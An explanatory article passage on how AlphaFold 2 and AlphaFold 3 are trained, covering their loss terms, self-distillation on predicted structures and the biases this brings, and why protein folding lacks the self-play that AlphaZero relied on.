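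With this limit, or clamp, the loss therefore does not push a badly misplaced atom toward its correct position. The clamp is there to keep training stable. Consider a protein with two equal domains, each predicted perfectly but at the wrong angle to each other, so that every atom of one is on average 30 Å off as seen from the other. Half of the frame-atom pairs have no error. The loss is 0.5 with the clamp and 1.5 without it, all from the angle between the domains. Without the clamp, errors this large would dominate training while the network still had a lot to learn about the inside of each domain. According to Hayduk, AlphaFold 2 lifts the clamp in 10% of training batches, and only for the backbone, so large errors still affect training somewhat.

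*Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (2025) reports that FAPE can still be very unstable early in training and often needs a companion loss that sorts errors into bins. AlphaFold 2 has a binned loss for distances, described below.

Measuring from frames also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image. The two have the same distances between atoms, so a loss based only on distances would be the same for both. But an atom to the left of a residue in one is to its right in the other. Jumper and colleagues say AlphaFold learns handedness mainly from FAPE.

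FAPE corrects a prediction only weakly when it places one molecule against another at a completely wrong angle. Its penalty for a rotation error $\theta$ grows with $\sin(\theta/2)$, which flattens out near 180 degrees. At 170 degrees, a one-degree correction reduces the error by less than a tenth as much as it would near zero. *FAFE* (2024) found that most of AlphaFold 2's predictions for antibodies bound to their targets had rotation errors above 90 degrees, and argued that such cases had received too little training. The paper further trained the version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes on antibodies. The share of acceptable predictions rose from 18.8% to 37.5% with a variant of FAPE corrected for this flattening, but only to 25.0% with ordinary FAPE. The test was probably small, since every share in that comparison is a multiple of 1/32.

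### The other losses

FAPE is only part of what AlphaFold 2 minimises. The full loss in the main stage of training is

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{FAPE}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{aux}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{dist}} + 2.0\,L_{\text{msa}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{conf}}$$

| Term | What training compares with what | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{FAPE}}$ | The final positions of all atoms with the laboratory's | 0.5 |
| $L_{\text{aux}}$ | The backbone and the bond angles after each of the eight steps with the laboratory's | 0.5 |
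| $L_{\text{dist}}$ | The predicted distance between each pair of residues with the measured one | 0.3 |
| $L_{\text{msa}}$ | The network's guesses for the hidden letters of the alignment with the real letters | 2.0 |
| $L_{\text{conf}}$ | The network's estimate of its own lDDT with the lDDT it achieved | 0.01 |

The loss terms have different natural sizes, so their weights don't give their shares of the total. For the distance loss, the network uses the pair table to spread probability over 64 bins, each about 0.3 Å wide, covering roughly 2 to 22 Å. The last bin also includes all greater distances. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability in the correct bin. An untrained network spreads its probability evenly, so the loss starts at $\log 64 \approx 4.16$ and contributes about 1.25 after weighting. A clamped FAPE can't exceed 1 and is weighted by half, so it contributes at most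 0.5. The distance term therefore outweighs the final FAPE early in training. It also acts on the pair table directly, before the structure module has produced a usable shape.

The program hides some letters in the alignment, and the network has to predict them. Suppose column 80 is hidden in one sequence and column 30 shows a bulky residue there. A network that has learned the link between the two columns will guess a small residue for column 80. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the letter that was in the alignment. The task trains the network to learn how residues change together without being given a formula. Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, presented this task as a generalisation of the older co-evolution methods in his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*.

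The confidence loss trains the pLDDT. The training program calculates the lDDT of the predicted structure at each residue, and the network predicts which of 50 bins, each 2 points wide, this score will fall into. If the true score at a residue is 83, the correct bin is 82 to 84. The pLDDT is the average over the bins, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Unlike the coordinates, this label depends on the network's own prediction, much as the outcome $z$ depends on AlphaZero's own play, but calculating it still requires a solved structure. Only structures with a resolution of 3 Å or better count towards the confidence loss, because lower-resolution structures are too imprecise to score an accurate prediction.

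The final stage of training, called fine-tuning, adds a penalty for overlapping atoms and impossible bond lengths and angles. It also trains the network to predict which atoms were located in the experiment, because flexible parts of a protein are often missing from the deposited structure.

### How much training this takes

The main stage of training runs for about 10 million samples, in batches of 128, with one sample on each of 128 third-generation TPU cores. It takes around a week. Fine-tuning, with stretches of 384 residues and larger alignments, takes about four more days.

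AlphaFold trains on ten million samples from an archive of fewer than 170,000 entries, so it trains on the same structures many times. Each time, it gets a different crop of the structure and a different selection of sequences from the alignment. The coordinates it learns to predict never change, whereas AlphaZero's targets improve as its play improves. AlphaFold has the advantage at the start, when it learns from experimental structures and AlphaZero learns from random games. But because AlphaFold's targets are fixed, further training on the same archive gives diminishing returns.

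### Structures, sequences and geometry

AlphaZero's main outside input was the rules of the game. AlphaFold 2 had three kinds of outside input, which differ greatly in quantity and cost.

Labelled structures are the scarcest of AlphaFold's training data. They are the only source of coordinates, so training can check whether a predicted shape is right only by comparing it with them.

Unlabelled sequences are plentiful. *Protein AI Series Part 8*, a 2026 post on a researcher's blog, puts the ratio of known sequences to solved structures at about 1,000 to 1. The unlabelled sequences enter the network as rows of alignments and supply the labels for the hidden letters. A sequence from an unknown bacterium in a soil sample can therefore improve the prediction for a related human protein.

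AlphaFold's frames, triangle updates, rigid backbone units and tables of standard amino acid shapes encode geometric facts that hold for every protein, so the network does not have to learn them from the data. According to Jumper's lecture, after AlphaFold 1 the team spent time predicting structures without evolutionary information to learn how to build physics into a network. AlphaFold 1 had predicted distances and angles, and a separate program then adjusted a model of the chain to fit them. Around October 2018 the team instead fed AlphaFold 1's distance predictions into an early structure module. The result was about 2 GDT points worse than the published system, but close enough to suggest that a network could produce the coordinates itself. Once the network did so, training could use errors in the final structure to correct every earlier stage of the calculation.

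AlphaFold 2's built-in knowledge is far from a full physical theory. It has no formula for the energy of a hydrogen bond, the weak attraction that holds much of a protein's structure together, yet it places hydrogen bonds well. Jumper and colleagues attribute this to learning from PDB data with few hand-made features, and say the network's geometric design lets it learn more from the limited data.

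### The structure most likely to appear in the PDB

Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold as trained to produce the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure". This is a narrower goal than predicting the shape a protein takes in a living cell. The label for each chain is the structure that the depositing laboratory found under its own conditions, which might include a crystal, a drug or several other proteins.

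If nearly every solved structure in a protein family contains the same binding partner, AlphaFold 2 can learn the shape that goes with that partner without ever receiving it as input. For example, one CASP target binds a zinc ion. AlphaFold 2 cannot represent zinc, but it arranged the surrounding side chains correctly. It can also model proteins that fold only around haem, an iron-containing group.

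AlphaFold 2 is much weaker on chains with few internal contacts and many contacts with different chains, because it can't predict those partners from the sequence. An example is a domain that bridges other parts of a large complex and gets its shape almost entirely from them. AlphaFold 2 does better with chains that bind copies of themselves, even closely intertwined ones, because the one sequence it receives describes every partner.

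The archive can hold different structures for the same sequence when a protein moves. Suppose a protein has an open and a closed state, with one domain shifted by 30 Å between them, and the archive holds eight closed entries and two open ones. The network gets the same sequence each time and must predict one structure. For the moving domain's atoms, measured relative to the rest of the protein, always predicting the closed state gives an average clamped loss of 0.2, and always predicting the open state gives 0.8. A structure halfway between is 15 Å from both, which is beyond the clamping limit, so its loss is always 1.0. The loss is therefore lowest when the network predicts the closed state, even if the protein is usually open in the cell.

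The latest version has a similar limitation. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cereblon, part of the machinery that marks proteins for destruction. Cereblon is open when empty and closes when it binds certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases, and all ten samples of the empty protein were closed. Running the model repeatedly from different random starts does not reproduce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution.

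The archive also has gaps that no training method can fill. According to *Protein AI Series Part 8*, it over-represents stable, compact, soluble proteins that crystallise easily, proteins of interest to drug companies, and proteins from humans, the gut bacterium *E. coli* and baker's yeast. It under-represents proteins embedded in cell membranes, which make up about 30% of all proteins, and proteins with stretches that have no fixed shape. Weighting by cluster size keeps frequently solved proteins from dominating training, but it cannot supply structures for a family that no laboratory has solved.

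Electron microscopy has become almost as common as crystallography and has allowed researchers to determine the structures of more membrane proteins and large complexes. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which examines proteins in solution and yields a set of models instead of one, accounted for only 1.3% of the structures that laboratories deposited in 2025, according to RCSB PDB.

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) began with seven structures. It held 28,680 at the end of 2004, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*, and passed 200,000 in 2023, according to PDBj, its Japanese data centre. By September 2026 it held more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, a paper on a support tool for depositors. It released 17,589 new structures in 2025. While training on chess, AlphaZero played that many games against itself about every 13 seconds.

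### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 3 handles nearly every type of molecule in the PDB, not only proteins. The user enters sequences for the large molecules and a line of text describing the chemical structure of each small one. DeepMind redesigned the second half of the network for two reasons. Frames built on a protein backbone don't work for drug molecules, and DeepMind's own tests had shown that AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy without most of the structure module's complexity.

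AlphaFold 3 replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion module. During training, every atom in a laboratory-solved structure is shifted by a random amount, and the network learns to restore the original positions. A small disturbance might move a carbon atom from (10, 4, 7) to (10.4, 3.8, 7.1). To correct this, the network has to learn bond lengths and angles. A large disturbance might move the atom 50 Å, so restoring it depends on the overall arrangement of the complex. To make a prediction, the network starts from random noise and removes it in stages. It works directly with atom coordinates instead of frames and bond angles, and it doesn't need the penalties for broken bonds that AlphaFold 2 used in fine-tuning.

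Diffusion produces a range of possible structures, each sharply detailed even where the network is uncertain. Abramson and colleagues found that this leads to hallucination, in which the model predicts a compact structure for a stretch of protein that has none. They reduced the problem by also training on structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, the version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes. Some errors that the old design largely prevented have also returned. In a test on drug-like molecules, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had a mirror-image arrangement at some point in the molecule, even though the model had received the correct one as input.

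The alignment plays a smaller part in AlphaFold 3 than in AlphaFold 2. Four simple blocks process it, instead of 48 elaborate ones, and the network then discards it. The alignment therefore contributes only through the pair table, which another 48 blocks refine. AlphaFold 3 still needs homologues, and its accuracy on single proteins depends on alignment depth in much the same way as AlphaFold-Multimer's.

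AlphaFold 3 still learns from PDB structures, with data up to 30 September 2021 and the coordinates determined by experiment as labels. Some of its abilities peaked early in training and then declined while others were still improving. Abramson and colleagues think it had begun to overfit the few relevant examples in the archive, so they trained it on some types of example more often and others less often, and stopped when a weighted average of all the scores was at its best. A self-play system could have generated more examples of the kind it lacked.

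## What happens when AlphaFold trains on its own predictions

Three quarters of the examples used to train the final version of AlphaFold 2 were structures that an earlier version of the network had predicted. This method, called self-distillation, is easy to mistake for self-play because the system trains on its own output. Jumper and colleagues adapted it from image recognition, where one network labels a large set of unlabelled pictures and a second network learns from those labels under harder conditions.

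### The procedure

DeepMind first trained a network on PDB structures alone, which was enough for high accuracy. It then took protein sequences without known structures from Uniclust30, a public collection that groups similar sequences. According to *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, a post on a protein-modelling blog, DeepMind started with 6.3 million sequences, removed near-duplicates, and kept those between 200 and 1,024 residues long whose alignments had at least 200 rows, which left 355,993. The minimum number of rows matters because AlphaFold is unreliable on alignments with few rows.

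The first network predicted a structure for each sequence from its whole alignment, and a filter marked the residues where the prediction was too uncertain to use. DeepMind then trained a new network of the same design from random parameters, taking 75% of the training examples from the predicted set and 25% from the PDB. Over about 10 million samples, each predicted structure appeared roughly 21 times.

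The new network had a harder task than the first. For a protein of 700 residues with 5,000 homologues, the first network had the full sequence and all 5,000 rows of the alignment. The second received a random stretch, perhaps residues 301 to 556, and an alignment thinned to 1,000 rows. If contact with residue 40 holds residue 320 in place, the second network has to position residue 320 without residue 40 in its input. Cropping and thinning therefore make it difficult for the second network to simply repeat the first one's calculation.

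### What the filter measures

DeepMind compared AlphaFold 2's distance probabilities for each pair of residues with a reference, the typical probabilities for two residues equally far apart along the chain, which it calculated from 1,000 random sequences. A prediction close to the reference adds little to what the separation alone would suggest. *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* gives the confidence at residue $i$ as

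$$c_i = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{ref},|i-j|}\,\|\,p_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $N_i$ contains the residues within 128 positions of $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training ignores the errors at any residue where $c_i$ is below 0.5.

Suppose there were only four possible distances and the reference gave each a probability of 0.25. A prediction of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has a divergence of 0.05, and a residue whose pairs all look like this drops out of training. A prediction of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has a divergence of 1.22 and easily passes. It would pass even if the true distance were the fourth one, because the filter measures how definite a prediction is, not whether it is correct.

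Hayduk describes a simpler filter that keeps predictions with a pLDDT above 70. The formula is much more specific, so it is probably what DeepMind used. Either way, the network that made the prediction also estimates the confidence.

### The size of the gain

To measure what each part of AlphaFold 2 contributes, Jumper and colleagues trained versions that each had one component changed. They tested them on 87 protein domains from the 2020 CASP round and on 2,261 newer PDB chains that had little or no usable template. They report that self-distillation improved accuracy considerably. Hayduk puts the gain at one or two GDT points on the CASP proteins.

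GDT averages four percentages, one for each distance limit, so a two-point gain in a protein of 100 residues means eight more cases of a residue falling within a limit. That is useful at this level of accuracy, but smaller than the 6.1 points AlphaFold 2 lost without the two collections of environmental sequences. Given its lead over the next best method, AlphaFold 2 would almost certainly have won the 2020 round without training on its own predictions, whereas AlphaZero would have had nothing to train on without self-play.

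### Comparison with AlphaZero's cycle

| Step | AlphaZero | AlphaFold 2's self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the inputs | Positions from its own games | Natural protein sequences |
| How the label improves on the network's own output | 800 simulations per move | The first network uses the whole protein and the whole alignment |
| Outside check on the label | The result of the game under the rules | None |
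| Repetition | Continuous, over 700,000 training steps | Once |

In both procedures, the network in training must learn to predict labels without some of the information used to make them. AlphaZero's search gives better move probabilities than the network alone. The first AlphaFold network, with its fuller inputs, gives better structures than the second could produce from a crop and a thinned alignment.

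Self-play can correct AlphaZero's errors because each game is a real game of chess. Suppose the network gives a value of +0.9 to a position that is actually lost. When a self-play game reaches that position and the player to move goes on to lose, the label is −1 and the value term of the loss is $(-1-0.9)^2 = 3.61$, close to its maximum of 4, so training pushes the value down. AlphaFold's predictions, however, are estimates of structures nobody has measured. If the first AlphaFold network confidently packs a helix against the wrong side of a protein, the label contains that error, and the second network gets its lowest loss by repeating it.

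Suppose 200 of 1,000 predicted structures are wrong, and the filter passes 90% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones. It keeps 720 right structures and 30 wrong ones, which lowers the error rate from 20% to 4%. At 21 appearances each, the 30 wrong structures still supply 630 training samples. This example treats each structure as either right or wrong, although the real filter works on single residues.

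A stricter filter might pass half of the 800 right structures and 2% of the 200 wrong ones, leaving 400 right and 4 wrong. The error rate would fall to 1%, but the filter would discard 320 more correct structures than the looser one. These are likely to include the harder proteins, which the second network has most to learn from. No filter setting removes errors that the first network makes with full confidence. A laboratory could find those errors by solving the structures, which would take months or years for each one.

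### Why training on predictions still helps

The second network can become better than the first without any new measurements. One reason is that it learns to recover the first network's predicted structures from only a fifth of an alignment, which should make it better at predicting proteins whose alignments contain few sequences. The first network had to learn to work with such alignments from PDB structures alone.

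The predicted set also gives the second network a wider range of shapes and sequences to train on. Many protein families without a solved structure have deep alignments, so the first network can often predict them well.

Errors in the labels do less harm if they point in different directions. Suppose the first network misplaces the same kind of loop in 20 related proteins, by 2 Å in a different direction each time. The second network can't fit all 20 errors with a general rule, so it tends to learn a position near their average, which is close to the correct one. If the first network misplaces all 20 loops by 2 Å in the same direction, the second learns the error. Only the PDB structures in the remaining quarter of the training examples could then correct it, and only if they include similar loops.

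Repeating the procedure many times would therefore not work the way AlphaZero's loop does. A second round could correct more of the scattered errors, but it would pass the systematic ones on to the new network, which might assign them higher confidence than the old one did.

### Feeding a prediction back in

AlphaFold 2 also reuses its output within a single prediction, through repeated passes called recycling. Hayduk explains that for each training batch, the program picks the number of passes at random, then calculates the loss and adjusts the parameters only through the last pass. The network learns to give a usable structure after any number of passes, with little extra computation. The output of the earlier pass is used only as an input, and the label is the same structure as it would be without recycling.

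*The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, a 2021 commentary on the system's design, calls this kind of repeated refinement "very RL-like". It resembles reinforcement learning (RL) only in making repeated attempts, since AlphaFold 2 gets no reward for them during a prediction.

It is less clear how much recycling helps. Jumper and colleagues say that it contributes markedly to accuracy. But according to the commentary, the same published tests show that accuracy hardly changes if DeepMind removes either recycling or the structure module's geometric attention, which lets residues exchange information according to their positions in space. Removing both causes a large drop. If that reading is right, the two are largely interchangeable ways of refining a rough structure.

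### Choosing between predictions

For each protein, the program runs all five trained versions of AlphaFold 2 and keeps the structure with the highest average pLDDT, the network's confidence score. This resembles a search because it generates several candidates and picks one, but the network again scores its own predictions.

AlphaFold's confidence score predicts accuracy fairly well. Jumper and colleagues compared confidence with true accuracy for 10,795 chains that the PDB released after the training cut-off. On their fitted line, a chain with an average pLDDT of 90 had a true lDDT of about 88.6, so the estimate is about right on average. The correlation was 0.76, so confidence accounts for a little over half of the variation in accuracy between chains. But the test compared different proteins, and separating easy proteins from hard ones is easier than choosing the better of two similar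 models of the same protein. In the example, confidence is a good reason to reject the model that scored 62 but a weak reason to prefer the one that scored 91 over the one that scored 90.

The test also covers only proteins whose structures laboratories have solved. Nobody can calculate the correlation for families with no solved structure, where AlphaFold's confidence has to substitute for a measurement.

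The angle between two domains hardly affects lDDT, so a predicted structure can have a high pLDDT even if its domains are arranged wrongly. After the 2020 competition, DeepMind trained the networks further to predict the TM-score of their own predictions, which depends on the whole arrangement. On the same chains, this estimate, called pTM, correlated with the true TM-score at 0.85.

At the competition, DeepMind ran the main part of each network several times with different random selections from the alignment and combined the results. It later found that a single run was as accurate, or very nearly as accurate, and eight times faster. For a protein of 384 residues, the time for one network fell from 9.2 minutes to 1.1 minutes.

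### Larger sets of predicted structures

DeepMind did not release its predicted training set, so other groups built their own. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch and matched its accuracy. They chose about 270,000 sequences with deep and varied alignments from some 15 million candidates, predicted their structures with AlphaFold 2, and masked the low-confidence residues. The network's confidence was too high early in training, then too low, and became accurate only gradually, so an early version's confidence scores would have been a poor guide to the quality of its own labels.

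When Ahdritz and colleagues ran experiments that withheld parts of the PDB, they also left out the predicted structures, because AlphaFold 2 had trained on the whole archive and its predictions would have passed on information about the withheld structures. Even when AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of a protein that no laboratory has studied, it relies on what it learned from solved structures.

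Later models train on far larger sets. These are the approximate sizes:

| Model | Predicted structures | Source of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 356,000 | An earlier AlphaFold 2 |
| OpenFold | 270,000 | AlphaFold 2 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 41 million single proteins, plus smaller sets | AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-2 | 5 million | AlphaFold 2 and its predecessor, Boltz-1 |
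| SimpleFold (largest version) | 9 million | AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold |
| OpenFold3 | 13 million | AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 |
| SeedFold | 26.5 million | AlphaFold 2 |

Different models fill different gaps in AlphaFold 3's training data. Laboratory structures usually provide no label for flexible stretches, where AlphaFold 3 tended to hallucinate structure. AlphaFold-Multimer draws these stretches as long, loose ribbons, which biologists recognise as a sign that there is no fixed structure. According to *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, DeepMind therefore had AlphaFold-Multimer predict between 14,000 and 25,000 PDB proteins with missing residues and trained AlphaFold 3 on the results. The ribbons don't suggest a fold that doesn't exist, though they aren't measured positions, since a disordered stretch has no single position. An earlier AlphaFold 3 supplied the labels for about 65,000 RNA molecules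 and 16,000 pairings of proteins with DNA, which is self-distillation in the same sense as before.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3's confidence estimates only on PDB structures. Training them on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 would have taught the network to estimate its agreement with AlphaFold 2.

Predicted structures are especially important for models with less geometry built in. SeedFold uses diffusion like AlphaFold 3, and removing the predicted structures partway through training immediately lowered its accuracy on single proteins. The SeedFold paper attributes the drop to a difference in design. AlphaFold 2's structure module has the geometry of three-dimensional space built in, whereas a diffusion module has to learn it from examples, and 180,000 PDB structures are too few. OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, takes about 97% of its training data from predictions. Boltz-1,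 by contrast, trained on PDB structures alone for its last 15,000 steps.

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took this furthest. The model, built at Apple, has no alignment, pair table or triangle updates. It uses the same general-purpose network layers as image generators, and it learns that a rotated protein is still the same protein by training on randomly rotated copies. Its information about evolution comes from a protein language model, a network that learned sequence patterns by filling in hidden residues. The smaller versions train on about 160,000 PDB structures and some 2 million predicted ones. For one part of this set, the team required an average pLDDT above 85 and a standard deviation below 15, which excludes proteins with a good core and a badly predicted region. The largest version has 3 billion parameters, trains on about 9 million predicted structures, and is competitive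 with the best specialised models on standard tests.

AlphaFold 2 used alignments and geometric design to produce many of the structures that SimpleFold learned from. Part of what DeepMind built into its network therefore reaches SimpleFold through the labels, so SimpleFold's success does not mean that alignments and geometric design are unnecessary.

In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, released ESMFold2, another model based on a protein language model, and an atlas of 1.1 billion structures it had predicted. Most of the proteins come from soil, seawater and other environmental samples. In Callaway and Naddaf (2026), *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, the computational biologist Martin Steinegger says his main question is how well ESMFold2 predicts proteins very different from known ones. His team had found that the first ESMFold was not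 especially good at them. Such proteins would add the most to a training set, but their predicted structures are also the least certain.

### Systematic bias in predicted structures

A predicted structure can closely match the laboratory structure and still be a poor substitute for it in training. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, showed this with inverse folding, the task of finding a sequence that folds into a given backbone. They paired laboratory structures with AlphaFold 2's predictions of the same proteins. The two differed by only about 0.2 Å on average. They then trained four types of inverse-folding network separately on each set and tested them all on laboratory structures.

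The networks trained on laboratory structures recovered between 34% and 44% of the original amino acids, while those trained on AlphaFold's versions recovered between 17% and 28%. PiFold, which did best with laboratory data, fell furthest, from 43.8% to 17.2%. Tan and colleagues think stronger networks are better at picking up regularities that exist only in the predictions.

They found such regularities in the angles between neighbouring parts of the backbone. Laboratory structures cluster around a few favoured angles but also include many unusual ones. In AlphaFold's predictions the clusters are tighter, the unusual angles are rarer, and the bond lengths vary less. Some of the variation in laboratory structures is experimental error, but some is real, and a network that has never trained on the real variation does badly on structures that contain it. To reduce the bias, the researchers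 trained another network to repair laboratory structures in which they had displaced some atoms, then passed AlphaFold's predictions through it. Inverse-folding networks that trained on the corrected predictions did better on several tests.

Inverse folding depends on fine local detail, so this result doesn't show that the same bias harms structure prediction to a similar degree. OpenFold, SeedFold and SimpleFold all reached good accuracy with large shares of predicted data, but all three also trained on laboratory structures. A network trained only on predictions would have no examples of the variation that AlphaFold smooths away.

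Some predictions in the AlphaFold database may also be wrong in larger ways. NVIDIA reports that the database contains structures that other leading models do not reproduce from the same sequences, and that in some cases AlphaFold 2 itself does not reproduce. For its own training set, the company took representative shapes from the database, used a program to design new sequences for each, and ran a folding model on those sequences to obtain structures that match them. Requiring models to agree is a stricter filter than relying on one model's confidence, but it cannot remove errors the models share, which are a real possibility when they have all learned from the same archive.

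## What self-play requires and protein folding lacks

AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 differ in where their training examples come from and in what can check the answers.

| | AlphaZero | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | Its own games | Structures solved by laboratories, plus an earlier version's predictions |
| Target | The search's move probabilities and the result of the game | The positions of the atoms |
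| Who scores an attempt | The program itself, by applying the rules | Nobody, until a laboratory has solved the structure |
| More examples on demand? | Yes, for the price of computing time | No, each new structure takes months or years of laboratory work |
| Search at run time | Tree search, about 60,000 positions per second in match play | No search, only repeated passes and a choice among five predictions |
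| Ceiling on performance | Perfect play in theory, in practice limited by the positions self-play visits | The accuracy of the experiments and the range of proteins they cover |

AlphaZero's self-play needs exact rules that determine the next state, a final score that is quick to compute and certain, and an opponent that gets stronger as the learner improves. Chess has all of these. Protein folding lacks a quick and certain score, and this is a bigger obstacle than the other gaps.

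### DeepMind's first attempts

In March 2016, during the match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, Hassabis told David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, that DeepMind could now solve protein folding. According to Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, the team first tried deep reinforcement learning, the approach that had worked for Go. Kahn writes that this proved difficult because a protein has even more possible shapes than Go has moves, and because there was no good equivalent of self-play. Hassabis described the problem as "sort of playing against Nature."

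The number of possible shapes cannot be the main reason AlphaFold did not learn the way AlphaZero did, because supervised learning succeeded despite the same number. Protein folding's lack of an equivalent to self-play is a more serious obstacle.

Jumper later gave a similar account in a June 2025 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025). He said that the early work explored reinforcement learning and energy minimisation, and that these were wrong directions. A version of energy minimisation, which searches for the shape with the lowest calculated energy, survived in AlphaFold 1. The system adjusted the chain step by step to lower a score that Jumper called a "protein-specific potential" in his Nobel lecture. But the score came from a network trained on PDB structures, so even this search relied on supervised learning.

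In *Inside DeepMind's four-year mission to solve one of biology's greatest challenges* (Williams, 2020), Jumper explains how AlphaFold differs from AlphaGo. He says a protein is not "an environment an algorithm interacts with", and that predicting its structure is more a process of deduction, in which "we know what the answer is supposed to be". This describes AlphaFold's training well, but it does not rule out reinforcement learning. An algorithm could learn to bend a chain step by step if there were a reliable way to score the finished shape.

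### Data or a simulator

The three criteria in Hassabis's Nobel lecture include having either plentiful data or a simulator, so they allow for both methods. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says that a problem ideally has both data and a simulator, and that a system may be able to learn the simulator.

| Criterion | Go | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|
| Enormous space of solutions | About 10^170 positions | About 10^300 shapes for a typical protein |
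| Clear objective | Win the game | Lowest free energy in nature, closeness to a solved structure in training |
| Plentiful data | Human game records, which AlphaGo Zero didn't need | About 150,000 structures, "just about enough" according to Hassabis |
| Accurate, efficient simulator | The rules | None that is both accurate and efficient |

Because AlphaFold learns from a fixed supply of data, the design of its network matters a lot. In a talk transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, Jumper says another laboratory trained AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the available data and found it at least as accurate as AlphaFold 1. By that measure, he says, DeepMind's research ideas were equivalent to a hundredfold increase in data.

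### Exact rules for the next state

Whether proteins have rules as exact as those of chess depends on what counts as a move.

If a move is a physical motion, the next state depends on the forces between thousands of atoms, including the atoms in the surrounding water. Quantum mechanics describes these forces, but nobody can solve its equations exactly for a system of this size, so simulations approximate the forces.

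If a move is a change to a proposed shape, such as turning one bond by 30 degrees, a program can calculate the next shape exactly with very little computation. Such moves are enough for structure prediction, where only the final shape matters. A system could therefore treat building a protein as a game with exact rules for its moves, as long as it had a reliable way to score the result.

### A cheap and certain score

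There is a natural candidate for the score. In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein takes the shape that minimises the free energy of the system. Free energy combines the attractions and repulsions between atoms with the number of ways the chain and the water around it can be arranged. If two states differ in free energy by $\Delta G$, the ratio of the time a protein spends in each is

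$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{\Delta G/k_BT}$$

where state 1 has the lower free energy, $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature $k_BT$ is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), so a difference of 1 kcal/mol makes the lower state about five times as common.

A folded protein and its unfolded chain typically differ in free energy by only 5 to 15 kcal/mol, about the strength of a few hydrogen bonds. Thousands of much larger contributions nearly cancel to leave this difference, so small errors in an energy formula can change which shape has the lowest calculated energy.

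Searching makes errors in the scoring formula more harmful. Suppose the native structure, the shape the protein takes in nature, is 8 kcal/mol lower in energy than each of 1,000 wrong shapes. Suppose the formula scores the native structure correctly but misjudges each wrong shape by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 kcal/mol. About four of the wrong shapes will then score better than the native structure. Among a million wrong shapes, about 3,800 will. A longer search is therefore more likely to find one of these errors, and reinforcement learning would train the network to produce them. A chess search can't find a false checkmate, because the rules define checkmate exactly.

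The rules of chess define checkmate, but the native structure of a protein such as ORF8 is a fact about nature, and a formula can only estimate it until a laboratory measures it. Kahn cites an estimate by University of Toronto researchers that determining one structure by X-ray crystallography takes about 12 months and $120,000. At that price, solving one structure for each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would cost about $5.3 trillion.

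There is also little reason to use reinforcement learning on a protein whose structure is known, because supervised learning makes better use of the same information. The solved structure of ORF8, for example, gives the positions of roughly a thousand atoms. A reward would reduce this information to one number, such as a GDT of 62, and the system would have to find out by trial and error which atoms were wrong. The supervised loss shows which way to move each atom that is not too far off. Unsolved proteins don't provide a reliable reward.

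### An opponent that gets harder

In self-play, the opponent keeps the task at a useful level of difficulty. A player learns little from opponents who are much stronger or much weaker. Because both sides improve together, AlphaZero can keep learning from its games, and stronger play leads to positions that neither side would have reached before.

Proteins do not become harder to predict as the model improves, whereas an opponent in self-play gets stronger along with the learner. Predicting the structure of ORF8, a SARS-CoV-2 protein, is the same problem at the end of training as at the start. Trainers can present short proteins before long ones, but that only reorders a fixed set of problems.

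The lack of an opponent explains why DeepMind could not use self-play in the strict sense, but not why reinforcement learning failed. Before AlphaGo, DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to teach a program Atari games such as Breakout, in which the player has no opponent. Those games showed a score on the screen, which the program could read as often as needed. A comparable score for proteins would have allowed a one-player version of the method, and several groups have looked for one.

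### Molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of atoms. A force field, a set of formulas with adjustable constants, gives the force on each atom from its bonds, its electric charge and its neighbours. The program moves every atom a short distance according to these forces, recalculates the forces, and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second).

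The strongest demonstration that physical simulation can fold proteins came from D. E. Shaw Research in New York, which built a supercomputer called Anton to run such simulations. Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011), in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, simulated 12 small protein domains of 10 to 80 residues in water. They ran the main simulations near each protein's melting temperature so that it would fold and unfold repeatedly. Eleven folded into their experimental structures. The twelfth did not, but a related protein that the team used in its place did. For 8 of the 12, the typical folded shape was within 2 Å of the experimental one. The simulations did not use solved structures as a guide, so this is good evidence for Anfinsen's idea, at least for small proteins.

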